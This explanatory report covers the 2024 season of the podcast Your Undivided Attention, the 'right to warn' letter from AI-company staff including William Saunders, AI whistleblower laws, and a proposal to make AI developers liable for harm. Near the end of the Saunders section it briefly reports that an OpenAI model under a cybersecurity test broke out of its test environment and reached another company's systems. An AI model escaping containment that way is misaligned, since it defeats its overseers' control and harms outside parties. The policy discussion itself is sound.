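# The podcast Your Undivided Attention in 2024: AI companions, whistleblowers and AI governance

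## The podcast, its hosts and its 2024 episodes

*Your Undivided Attention* is an interview podcast about how technology affects people and societies. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a nonprofit in San Francisco, has produced it since 2019 and releases an episode roughly every two weeks. In its early years the show dealt mostly with social media. By 2024 nearly all of it concerned artificial intelligence, from companion chatbots to autonomous weapons.

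The Center for Humane Technology (CHT), in *Impact and Story*, traces its origin to a slide presentation that Tristan Harris wrote in the early 2010s, when he was a design ethicist at Google. Harris had come to think that apps were wearing down people's ability to focus. His slides, titled "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", went viral. In 2018, a year before its podcast began, he founded CHT with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando, and he is now its president.

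Raskin, the show's other original host, is an interface designer. DWeb Camp (2023), a gathering of web developers in California, introduced him as a former head of user experience at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. He is also known for designing infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts so that a page never ends. CHT now lists it among addictive features. Raskin also co-founded the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication, so he does not oppose AI as such. CHT is small, with 17 staff in 2024 and spending of about $6.3 million.

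### The race to engagement

The first full episode, on 10 June 2019, was about slot machines. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll described how casinos keep gamblers in a loop of play, and how the same designs had appeared on smartphones. CHT has made the argument behind that comparison ever since, and later applied it to AI.

Social networks are usually free to use and earn their money from advertising, so their income rises with the time people spend on them. They compete for that time, because an hour spent on TikTok is an hour not spent on Facebook. If one company finds a feature that keeps people on its network a little longer, its rivals must copy it or lose users. Once they have all copied it, none has an advantage, and the next gain has to come from a feature that is even harder to stop using. In the notes to an episode of *Your Undivided Attention* on long-term investing, the Center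 for Humane Technology (CHT) gave TikTok, Facebook and Twitter as its example and called the result a "race to the bottom of our brainstems". The show also calls it the race to engagement.

In a simplified example, two apps split a user's two free hours evenly. If the first adds videos that play automatically, it gets ninety minutes and the second gets thirty. If the second then adds them too, the user stays up half an hour later and each app gets seventy-five minutes. Each company gets more of the user's time with the feature, whether or not the other has it, and a company that dropped it alone would fall to thirty minutes.

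The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) calls this a "multipolar trap", in which competitors push one another into a result that none of them wanted. The toy case suggests a less generous reading, since both companies end up with more of the user's time and the user loses sleep. Either way, appealing to one company's conscience will not do much. *The Issues* lists the features that CHT thinks this competition has produced (red notification badges, feeds sorted by algorithm, rewards at unpredictable intervals and infinite scroll) and concludes that the incentives have to change for everyone. It quotes the investor Charlie Munger: "Show me the incentive, and I'll show you the outcome."

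The weakest step in CHT's argument is the inference from time spent to harm. People also spend long hours on things they value, and a service can keep its users because it is good. The argument works only if much of this time is spent in ways users would not, on reflection, have chosen. That is plausible for a feature built like a slot machine, but it has to be shown case by case for anything else.

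### "The AI Dilemma"

The turn to AI came in the spring of 2023. On 9 March, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4, Harris and Raskin gave a talk to technologists and decision-makers at a private gathering in San Francisco. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced them. The Center for Humane Technology released the talk as a podcast episode on 24 March and as a video, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), in April. By the spring of 2024, the video had about 3.4 million views.

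In its summary of the episode *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because algorithms were already choosing what billions of people saw. CHT argued that humanity lost that encounter and had still not repaired the business models behind it when large language models, the systems that generate text, brought the second. Harris and Raskin proposed three rules: a new technology creates new responsibilities; if it confers power, it starts a race; and if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy. They complained that companies were releasing AI systems to the public instead of testing them over time, and had already put chatbots into apps that children use, such as Snapchat. They said the makers of AI, not citizens, should bear the burden of proof.

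According to the summary, half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they fail to control AI. CHT's source is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. About one in six of the researchers contacted responded, and the question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. CHT could accurately have written "half of the researchers who answered".

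The race to engagement closely fits AI companion apps, which compete for a user's evenings just as social networks do. It fits other AI products less well. Every extra reply from a chatbot uses computing power that its maker must pay for, so the company may lose money on a customer who pays a flat monthly fee and talks all night. CHT mostly describes the companies that build the largest models as racing to be first to market and to dominate it. This race to release has the same structure, in that a company that pauses to test loses ground to one that does not, but it cuts into safety work rather than the user's sleep. William Saunders's complaint about OpenAI concerns the race to release, while the lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer concerns the race for attention. CHT's proposal on liability is an attempt to change the incentives in both.

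Two parts of American law determine how much the companies must pay for the harm these races cause. Product liability, which is mostly state law, lets people harmed by a defective product sue those who made or sold it. The defect can be an error in making one item, a flaw in the design of all of them, or a missing warning, and the injured person often does not have to prove that the maker was careless. This law developed around physical goods, and courts have disagreed over whether software is a product at all.

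Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, shields online services from most liability for content that other people post. If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not Facebook. The law does not protect a service from liability for material it helps to create, so it is unclear whether it covers chatbots, whose text is generated by the company's own model.

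### A third host and the year's releases

In 2024 the show gained a third voice, Daniel Barcay, who became CHT's executive director that March, according to The Org's staff directory entry *Daniel Barcay*. He had started as a software engineer at Google, where he worked on Google Earth, and the Center for Humane Technology's *Daniel Barcay* also lists later jobs at the satellite company Planet Labs and the investment firm Thiel Macro. On 23 May he and Harris interviewed a former Pentagon official for the Center for Humane Technology's *War is a Laboratory for AI with Paul Scharre* (2024).

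In early June the show's description on Apple Podcasts still named two hosts, but by late June it listed him alongside Harris and Raskin. He co-hosted again on 18 July, for the Center for Humane Technology's *Decoding Our DNA* (2024). He was still CHT's executive director and a co-host of the podcast in September 2025, when he was a guest on New Zealand radio for RNZ's *Why now's the time to put up guardrails around AI* (2025). CHT has since made Julie Guirado its executive director, and by late 2026 it again listed only Harris and Raskin as hosts.

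The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) put out 23 releases of *Your Undivided Attention* between 18 January and 19 December 2024. Twenty are numbered in its archive, from 82 to 101, though CHT mistakenly labelled both the Gary Marcus and the Yuval Noah Harari interviews 96 and never used 97. The other three are a conversation between the hosts, a bonus episode and a rerun of an August 2023 episode.

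| No. | Date (2024) | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 18 January | Josh Schrei, mythologist | Myth and the race to build human-level AI |
| 83 | 1 February | Mary Anne Franks, legal scholar | Sexual deepfakes |
| 84 | 13 February | Panel with Frances Haugen, Facebook whistleblower | Senate hearing with social media executives |
| 85 | 29 February | Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister | Democracy and elections |
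| 86 | March | Chris Miller, historian | The supply of AI chips |
| 87 | April | Jonathan Haidt, social psychologist | Teenagers, phones and mental health |
| 88 | April | Daron Acemoglu, economist | AI and jobs |
| 89 | 23 May | Paul Scharre, former Pentagon policymaker | Autonomous weapons |
| 90 | 7 June | William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI | The right to warn |
| 91 | 20 June | Petra Molnar, immigration lawyer | Surveillance at borders |
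| 92 | 4 July | Anil Seth, neuroscientist | AI consciousness |
| 93 | 18 July | Kevin Esvelt, biologist | AI and biological threats |
| – | 12 August | The hosts | AI since "The AI Dilemma" |
| 94 | 26 August | Margaret O'Mara, historian; Brody Mullins, journalist | Lobbying by technology companies |
| – | September | Esther Perel, psychotherapist (rerun) | Artificial intimacy |
| 95 | September | Casey Mock, CHT's policy director | Liability for harm done by AI |
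| 96 | September | Gary Marcus, computer scientist | Doubts about AI's progress |
| 96 | October | Yuval Noah Harari, historian | AI and culture |
| – | October | Oren Etzioni, head of TrueMedia.org | Detecting synthetic media |
| 98 | October | Megan Garcia, mother of Sewell Setzer | Her son's death |
| 99 | November | Meetali Jain, lawyer; Camille Carlton of CHT | The lawsuit against Character.AI |
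| 100 | November | Greg Epstein, author | Technology as a religion |
| 101 | 19 December | The hosts | Listeners' questions |

Companions and children make up the largest group of episodes: Haidt, Perel, the two on Setzer and much of the Senate panel. Three episodes covered elections and deepfakes (Franks, Tang, Etzioni), two besides the Senate panel covered law and lobbying, and war and borders had one each. Only Saunders spoke as an insider from an AI company, and only Seth discussed whether a machine could be conscious. The rest covered chips, jobs, biology and larger questions of culture and belief. Marcus was the year's only declared sceptic about the technology itself. He predicted that AI's exponential curve would soon flatten, which did not happen in the following two years. He also argued that society was unprepared for the AI it already had, a point that did not depend on the forecast.

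### How far to trust the show

The audience figures all come from the Center for Humane Technology (CHT). In the Apple Podcasts listing for *Your Undivided Attention*, Harris and Raskin claimed more than 20 million downloads by early June 2024. Harris's CHT staff biography describes the show as "consistently among the top ten technology podcasts" on Apple's service.

CHT also lobbies. Harris testified on disinformation before a committee of the House of Representatives in January 2020. In September 2023 he and Raskin spoke at a closed-door Senate forum on AI, where they criticised Meta's language model in front of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Under the video of "The A.I. Dilemma", CHT encouraged viewers to call their political representatives and ask for hearings. The podcast is part of this work. Mock, who laid out a liability framework on air, had the same employer as the hosts,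 and CHT lists the Character.AI litigation under its own "impact". In two of the three cases examined here, the interviewers therefore had a stake in what the guest was proposing. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, but there may be good objections that nobody raised on air.

CHT is fairly scrupulous about details. It prints corrections in its show notes, many of which MyPodcastData reproduces in *Explore every episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention*. When Mullins spoke of a "hundred million dollar" lobbying budget at AT&T in 2006 and 2007, CHT noted that it could not verify the budget and that the company actually spent $27.4 million on lobbying in 2006 and $16.5 million in 2007. CHT also corrects its hosts. Raskin said in October 2023 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected superintelligence in four years, and CHT corrected this to ten.

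Those two errors made things sound worse than they were, but others made them sound better. Haugen said Snap took three or four minutes to remove exploitative content, when the company's own median was six. The checking is not perfect either. In July 2023 CHT corrected Harris for calling the Social Media Victims Law Center a nonprofit, since it is a for-profit law firm, but later in the same notes described it as "a non-profit legal center".

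Nearly all these corrections concern names, dates and sums. Forecasts and claims about what drives a company are seldom corrected. CHT's summary of "The AI Dilemma" still includes the line about half of AI researchers, without a correction.

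## William Saunders and the right to warn about AI risks

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff warn the public about risks. One of them was William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI in February. On 7 June, Harris and Raskin interviewed him on *Your Undivided Attention* about what the Center for Humane Technology described in its show notes as "systemic issues at OpenAI".

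Saunders has a master's degree in computer science and had worked at Google and the research group Ought, according to *William Saunders*, a page from METR, an AI testing organisation he later joined and has since left. He spent three years on OpenAI's alignment team, which tried to make AI systems do what people intend. There he studied how to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check, and how to find out what happens inside a model. The team eventually became Superalignment, whose task was to prepare for systems smarter than their supervisors.

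Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024, according to an interview with him reported in Gary Marcus's *Scoop*. In his post *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), Saunders wrote that he had planned to leave mostly quietly, to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who stayed, but the exit paperwork changed his mind.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024 OpenAI lost its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who co-led its Superalignment team. Neowin reported in *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* that the team dissolved after these and other departures. Leike said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", according to TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a 'Right To Warn' About Looming Trouble*. Most others who left said nothing, because OpenAI's exit agreement barred them for life from criticising the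 company and even from admitting that the agreement existed, according to a report by Kelsey Piper of Vox that Pixel Envy quotes in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

OpenAI paid staff partly in equity, and a separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign the agreement if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Hasnain's blog quotes the letter from Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

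OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have", as Gizmodo reported. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it only about a month before. But Kwon had signed the separation letter, and Business Insider described a document from April 2023 with Altman's signature, though both men may have signed without reading every clause. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a declaration to a federal court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov was by then working for a competitor, Anthropic.

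OpenAI promised to change its policy and emailed former staff. Zvi Mowshowitz compares the wording of the emails in *OpenAI #8* (2024), a post that collects statements from many of those involved. Some emails released people from the non-disparagement clause, but Saunders reported a weaker version in which OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Jeremy Schlatter, an early employee, noticed that his email allowed him to criticise OpenAI but not to mention that he had ever promised not to, so he asked for permission before disclosing the promise. Piper was still confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the agreements widely.

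### What the letter asked for

Seven of the 13 signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave their names, including Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and Saunders. The other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

Its central argument is that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but in 2024 few laws said how an AI company had to test a model or when it could release one. Even a reckless release might therefore involve no violation to report. Sayidali and colleagues note that a federal statute protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" but covers only government employees, and that most states other than New York protect only reports of legal violations. California,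 where OpenAI has its headquarters, was one of those states.

The signatories wanted companies to fill the gap themselves by committing to four principles. The first, aimed directly at OpenAI's exit paperwork, was to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk and punishing critics through their vested equity.

The second was an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Staff had to be able to verify that it was anonymous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of Superalignment, had sent OpenAI's board a memo on weak security under his own name. By his account, the company gave him a formal warning and later fired him, saying it was firing him rather than warning him again because of the memo. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information, and Mowshowitz had only Aschenbrenner's side.

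The third principle was a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protected trade secrets. It dealt with pressures that remain even after a contract is cancelled. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, had signed the exit agreement but thought other things did more to keep people quiet. She listed confidentiality agreements, the fear that a company would make life harder for one's colleagues, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts.

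The fourth was the most contested. Under it, companies would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff would have to try it first, but until then they would be free to go public. Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, said the aim was to get companies to build and use such a process, which they might not do if they faced no consequences for neglecting it.

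Suppose an engineer at OpenAI in early 2024 is on a team testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The team asks for six weeks and gets one. They find nothing, but she thinks a week is too short to find much. No law requires the tests, so the release is lawful, and if the company fires her for complaining to her manager, she probably has no whistleblower claim. If she tells a journalist how long the tests took, she breaches her confidentiality agreement and may lose her equity as well as her job. If she resigns in order to speak, the exit papers make her give up either her equity or her freedom to speak.

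Under the four principles, she could report the shortened tests anonymously to the board, a regulator and an outside expert body. She could also say publicly that she thought the testing was inadequate, as long as she didn't reveal secrets, and keep her equity if she left. If nobody acted on her report, she could publish the schedule itself. These protections would still depend on the company keeping its promise, and the signatories had just seen how one company treated departing employees.

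### What Saunders saw at OpenAI

Saunders gave his most specific account in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), for a Senate subcommittee hearing on 17 September. He told the senators that, for long periods, flaws in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He said that OpenAI had pioneered some tests for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He also said that Superalignment's leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

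In his post he described an argument over the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for measuring the risks of its models. The highest risk level, "Critical", included systems that could help create a pathogen able to kill millions. The first draft did not rule out releasing such a system, and a senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI committed to not releasing models rated High or Critical unless it could first reduce the risk. He gave the company credit for that, but it still troubled him that the chief executive would make the main decision on whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the internal safety advisers. Many or all of those who had spoken up with him later left the company.

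Saunders said on another podcast that he had often asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the *Titanic*, Tangermann reported in *Safety Theater*. He said he had resigned because he did not want to work for the "Titanic of AI".

None of this reveals a secret about a dangerous model, and Saunders told Marcus that no specific technology had worried him. In June 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic to the whistleblowers but observed that the harms done by language models had so far been funnier than they were terrifying. The lack of a scandal does little to weaken Saunders's case, because his complaint was that OpenAI would handle a dangerous model badly once it had one. His statement about security is his strongest evidence, because it is first-hand and an investigator could check it against the company's records. Aschenbrenner's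 memo also supports it. The claim that OpenAI put deployment before rigour is harder to assess, because Saunders did not tell the senators which tests it had cut short.

Saunders also thought it "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years", which means by September 2027. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Marcus did not find such a date plausible. As of December 2026, AI does not yet do most human jobs, but the forecast has nine months to run and looks much less bold than it did. In November, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's own AI development. On the shortest estimates, they wrote, AI might be able to train a more powerful successor by itself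 as soon as the summer of 2027. Saunders had also warned of systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own. In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment through an unknown flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Secrets, trust and mistaken warnings

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the signatories that they were making a serious error. He agreed that whistleblower protections were necessary, but thought that releasing confidential information from a leading AI company could be outright dangerous, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to do so on their own judgement. He would have accepted a request limited to discussing risk without confidential material. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later stop the launch or attack it in public.

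"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories wanted. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and go through an adequate process first. On trust, Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues brought her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing she might delay the launch. But she was describing objections raised inside a company, while Achiam was worried about what people would do outside it.

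Mowshowitz, who supported the rest of the letter, thought the principle on publishing confidential information went too far. He did not believe any company's promise not to retaliate, and he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He thought someone who sees a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences, but that a company should not sue or blacklist them.

Staff can also be wrong. As a safeguard, the letter proposes that the board, a regulator or outside experts normally examine a concern before the public hears of it, but it does not specify who decides that this process has failed. An employee may feel ignored even if the board considered the warning carefully and rejected it for good reasons. The legislators who took up the signatories' cause have avoided this problem by leaving disclosure to the public out of their bills.

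### What companies and legislatures have adopted

OpenAI made no new commitments in its first response to the letter. A spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. However, Hilton acknowledged that OpenAI had already retracted a clause under which staff fired for breaching confidentiality could lose vested equity. Anthropic already had an anonymous hotline for reports that it was breaking its own safety policy.

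California's legislature acted first. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which included a whistleblower clause Saunders had supported, but the governor vetoed the bill and then convened a working group on AI policy (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). SB 53 followed in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

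This changes the position of the engineer in the example. If her company promised six weeks of tests in its framework and ran only one week, it has broken the law, and any employee may report it to the authorities. If the company promised nothing that specific, she has to rely on a narrower right, which only covers staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving a biological weapon. She would need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and a suspicion that one week of tests was too short might not be enough.

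Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. "Illusion" is too harsh, because any employee can now report a wide range of conduct as a breach of SB 53 itself. The protection in court is also substantial. Once a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the state's own penalty is weak, at no more than $10,000 per violation according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

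In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), and the Center for Humane Technology signed a letter supporting it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Not passed |
| Who may report a danger that breaks no law | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
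| Which dangers | Catastrophic risks only | Any substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
| Reports outside the company | State attorney general, federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Reports to the press or public | Not protected | Not protected |
| Main remedies | Court orders, damages, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

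The bill would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, the kind Saunders described to the Senate. Employment contracts could not waive these rights or force disputes into private arbitration. The bill and its House companion were still pending in September 2026, when Smulison argued for them in *The Future of AI Regulation*. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Any of these proposals that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

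Of the letter's demands, the call to end non-disparagement agreements has come closest to success, because OpenAI yielded to public pressure. SB 53 also voids any contract that would stop covered staff from making a protected report, but it does not ban non-disparagement agreements themselves.

California law requires part of the anonymous process. Large developers must let covered staff report anonymously inside the company, and must send monthly updates on each report and inform directors every quarter. LawAI points out that companies may still try to identify the person who reported, so the anonymity is not verifiable. The law also does not provide for the independent expert organisation that the signatories wanted.

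A culture of open criticism is harder to create by law. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk would have done little to help her, because its definition of such risk excludes products that harm children one at a time. The federal bill might have covered her. In October, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cited further firings at OpenAI as evidence against self-regulation, though Koch works with AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer.

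Neither text meets the demand that staff be free to publish confidential warnings as a last resort. SB 53 even exempts whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state's attorney general must produce an annual summary of the reports, with names and trade secrets removed.

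## The proposal to make AI developers liable for harm

A whistleblower law helps regulators learn about a danger but doesn't compensate people who are hurt. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode of 13 September 2024, *AI Is Moving Fast. We Need Laws that Will Too*, the center's policy director, Casey Mock, presented a plan to treat the riskiest AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers, whom injured people could sue. A company that rushed out a dangerous model would then have to pay for the damage, which would make rushing less attractive, though how much less depends on the plan's details.

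### What the framework would do

The Center for Humane Technology set out the plan in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*. The plan applies only to "inherently dangerous" AI. A system can qualify because of how powerful it is or how it is used. The systems that qualify by power are "dual-use foundation models", a term from President Biden's executive order of October 2023 for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a legislature would now need its own definition.) A much smaller system qualifies by use, for example if it helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, if it runs critical infrastructure, if it is part of a car or medical device, or if it influences voters.

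Companion chatbots are not on the list, so the framework would cover a companion app only if its underlying model were powerful enough to count as dual-use. This gap is surprising given how much CHT worries about such apps.

Developers would have to take reasonable care over design and warnings, and guard against foreseeable misuse. If a danger was discovered after release, they would have to respond with an update, a recall or a warning. A design would be "unreasonably unsafe" if the likelihood and seriousness of the harm outweighed the burden of a safer design and the usefulness lost by adopting it.

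Suppose hospitals use a large model to summarise prescriptions, and its errors cause $2 million of injuries a year. A filter that costs $500,000 a year would prevent $1.8 million of that. A developer that left it out would probably lose in court. But if the filter also blocked so many correct summaries that hospitals lost $3 million worth of useful work, the design without it would meet the legal standard, and an injured patient would get nothing from the developer unless the developer's warnings were inadequate. The framework is milder than the phrase "product liability" suggests, because a developer that took reasonable care does not have to pay.

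Developers would also have to test their systems at least as strictly as NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in its risk management guide. They would publish an "AI Data Sheet", modelled on the safety sheets for hazardous chemicals, covering training data, intended uses, known risks and the results of deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. Deployers would also have to manage and disclose risks. Small businesses would be exempt as deployers, but any company that materially changes a model would take on a developer's responsibilities.

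Under the framework, anyone harmed could sue the developer, but only the Attorney General could also sue a deployer. The Commerce Department could ask a court to make a developer or deployer comply with the preventive rules. A company that had followed those rules would be presumed to have acted reasonably, and the claimant would have to overcome that presumption. This would probably make juries harder to persuade, although it changes little formally because the claimant already has to prove that the product was unreasonably unsafe.

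CHT puts most of the liability on developers because the cost to society is lowest when the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply has to pay for it. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while deployers and customers usually cannot find out, and one fix by the developer protects everyone downstream. This is a good argument for making developers liable for flaws in the model itself, but it is weaker for one of CHT's own examples, *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 after they filed precedents that ChatGPT had invented. CHT cites the case to show the user paying instead of the developer, but the lawyers could have prevented the harm more cheaply than the developer by looking up the precedents, which would have taken a few minutes.

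### The Air Canada chatbot

The show notes link to another case in which the developer paid nothing. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy excluded requests made after the trip.

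Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

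The decision does not mention who built the chatbot. The airline said it predated generative AI, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*.

CHT's framework would almost certainly not have applied to the chatbot's builder, because an old customer-service bot is not a dual-use foundation model and decisions about plane fares are not among those that make a system high-risk. If the airline had used a modern large model, a customer like Moffatt could have sued the model's developer, but would have had to prove that a safer design or a better warning was reasonable and would have prevented the mistake. CHT also left the harms covered to be defined later. Its examples are unlawful acts, discrimination and physical injury, none of which obviously includes a lost refund.

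Meghan Bridges, a litigator, told National Magazine that the big unanswered question was whether an AI company owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. The framework from the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) would establish that duty for the systems it covers. But Air Canada knew its own refund policy and could easily have tested the chatbot against it, so Moffatt's case is a better argument for holding deployers liable than for holding developers liable. CHT's *Policy in Action* also claims that consumers harmed by an AI product have "no meaningful legal recourse", yet Moffatt won without a lawyer, although in Canada and over a small sum.

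### SB 1047

When the episode came out, Governor Gavin Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

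SB 1047 gave victims no new right to sue, though people often described it as a liability bill. Only the state's attorney general could seek penalties, and the maximum for a first violation that hurt someone was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a model trained on $100 million worth of computing. CHT's framework covered more systems and more kinds of harm, and let injured people bring their own cases.

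Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones used in risky settings might be just as dangerous. CHT's list of high-risk uses addresses that objection, but it would mean regulating many more companies. SB 53, the law that followed, does not let people harmed by a model sue for damages either.

### Can lawsuits make AI safer?

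Someone who sues has to show that the defendant caused the harm, which can be difficult with AI. Suppose a fraudster uses a fake video of Elon Musk to sell a pensioner $20,000 of worthless cryptocurrency. To hold the video model's developer liable, the pensioner must show that a better-designed model would have prevented the loss, even though the fraudster could have switched to a different model.

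Supporters of liability have tried to ease the burden of proof. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state law under which victims of an AI catastrophe would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Neither proposal helps the pensioner much, because both still require a link between the AI model and the loss.

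A catastrophe raises a further problem, because the damage may be more than the company can pay. A developer worth $200 billion might run a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the company can lose at most $200 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million. It would not pay $500 million for a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent four times that amount in expected damage.

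The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed on The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that when a careless company causes a small accident, courts should add punitive damages for the much larger disaster it had risked. The company would then pay for that risk while it still could. However, the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would leave most awards far below what his proposal requires.

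For the worst risks, blocking the harm directly makes more sense than liability. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and the show's guest on 18 July, wants companies that make DNA to order to check every request for dangerous sequences. His group had tested the existing checks, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Screening works whether or not AI helped the buyer, and nobody has to prove afterwards which model gave the advice. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules.

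Liability could also be hardest on small laboratories, which may not be able to pay for lawyers and insurance as Google can. CHT's exemption for small businesses does not cover developers. Those who publish a model for anyone to download face a particular problem because they cannot control or recall the copies. Defenders reply that whoever alters a model should be liable for the alteration. CHT's framework works this way, as does a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute.

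The AI LEAD Act has a similar exception, but its wording may not protect developers of open models. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. It is widely known in the field that users strip the safeguards from open models, so a court could decide that the developer should have expected this and remains liable. The bill also has no size threshold, so a student who publishes a small model would face the same rules as OpenAI.

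The last major objection is that judges and juries would make AI policy, slowly and differently in each state. CHT agrees that courts working alone would be slow, which is why it wants a statute. Other supporters trust existing law more. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence judges, is drafting principles on civil liability for AI. Mark Geistfeld, who is working on them, said on Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) that the project aims to determine what existing law would require if properly adapted to the technology. There are still few AI cases to work from.

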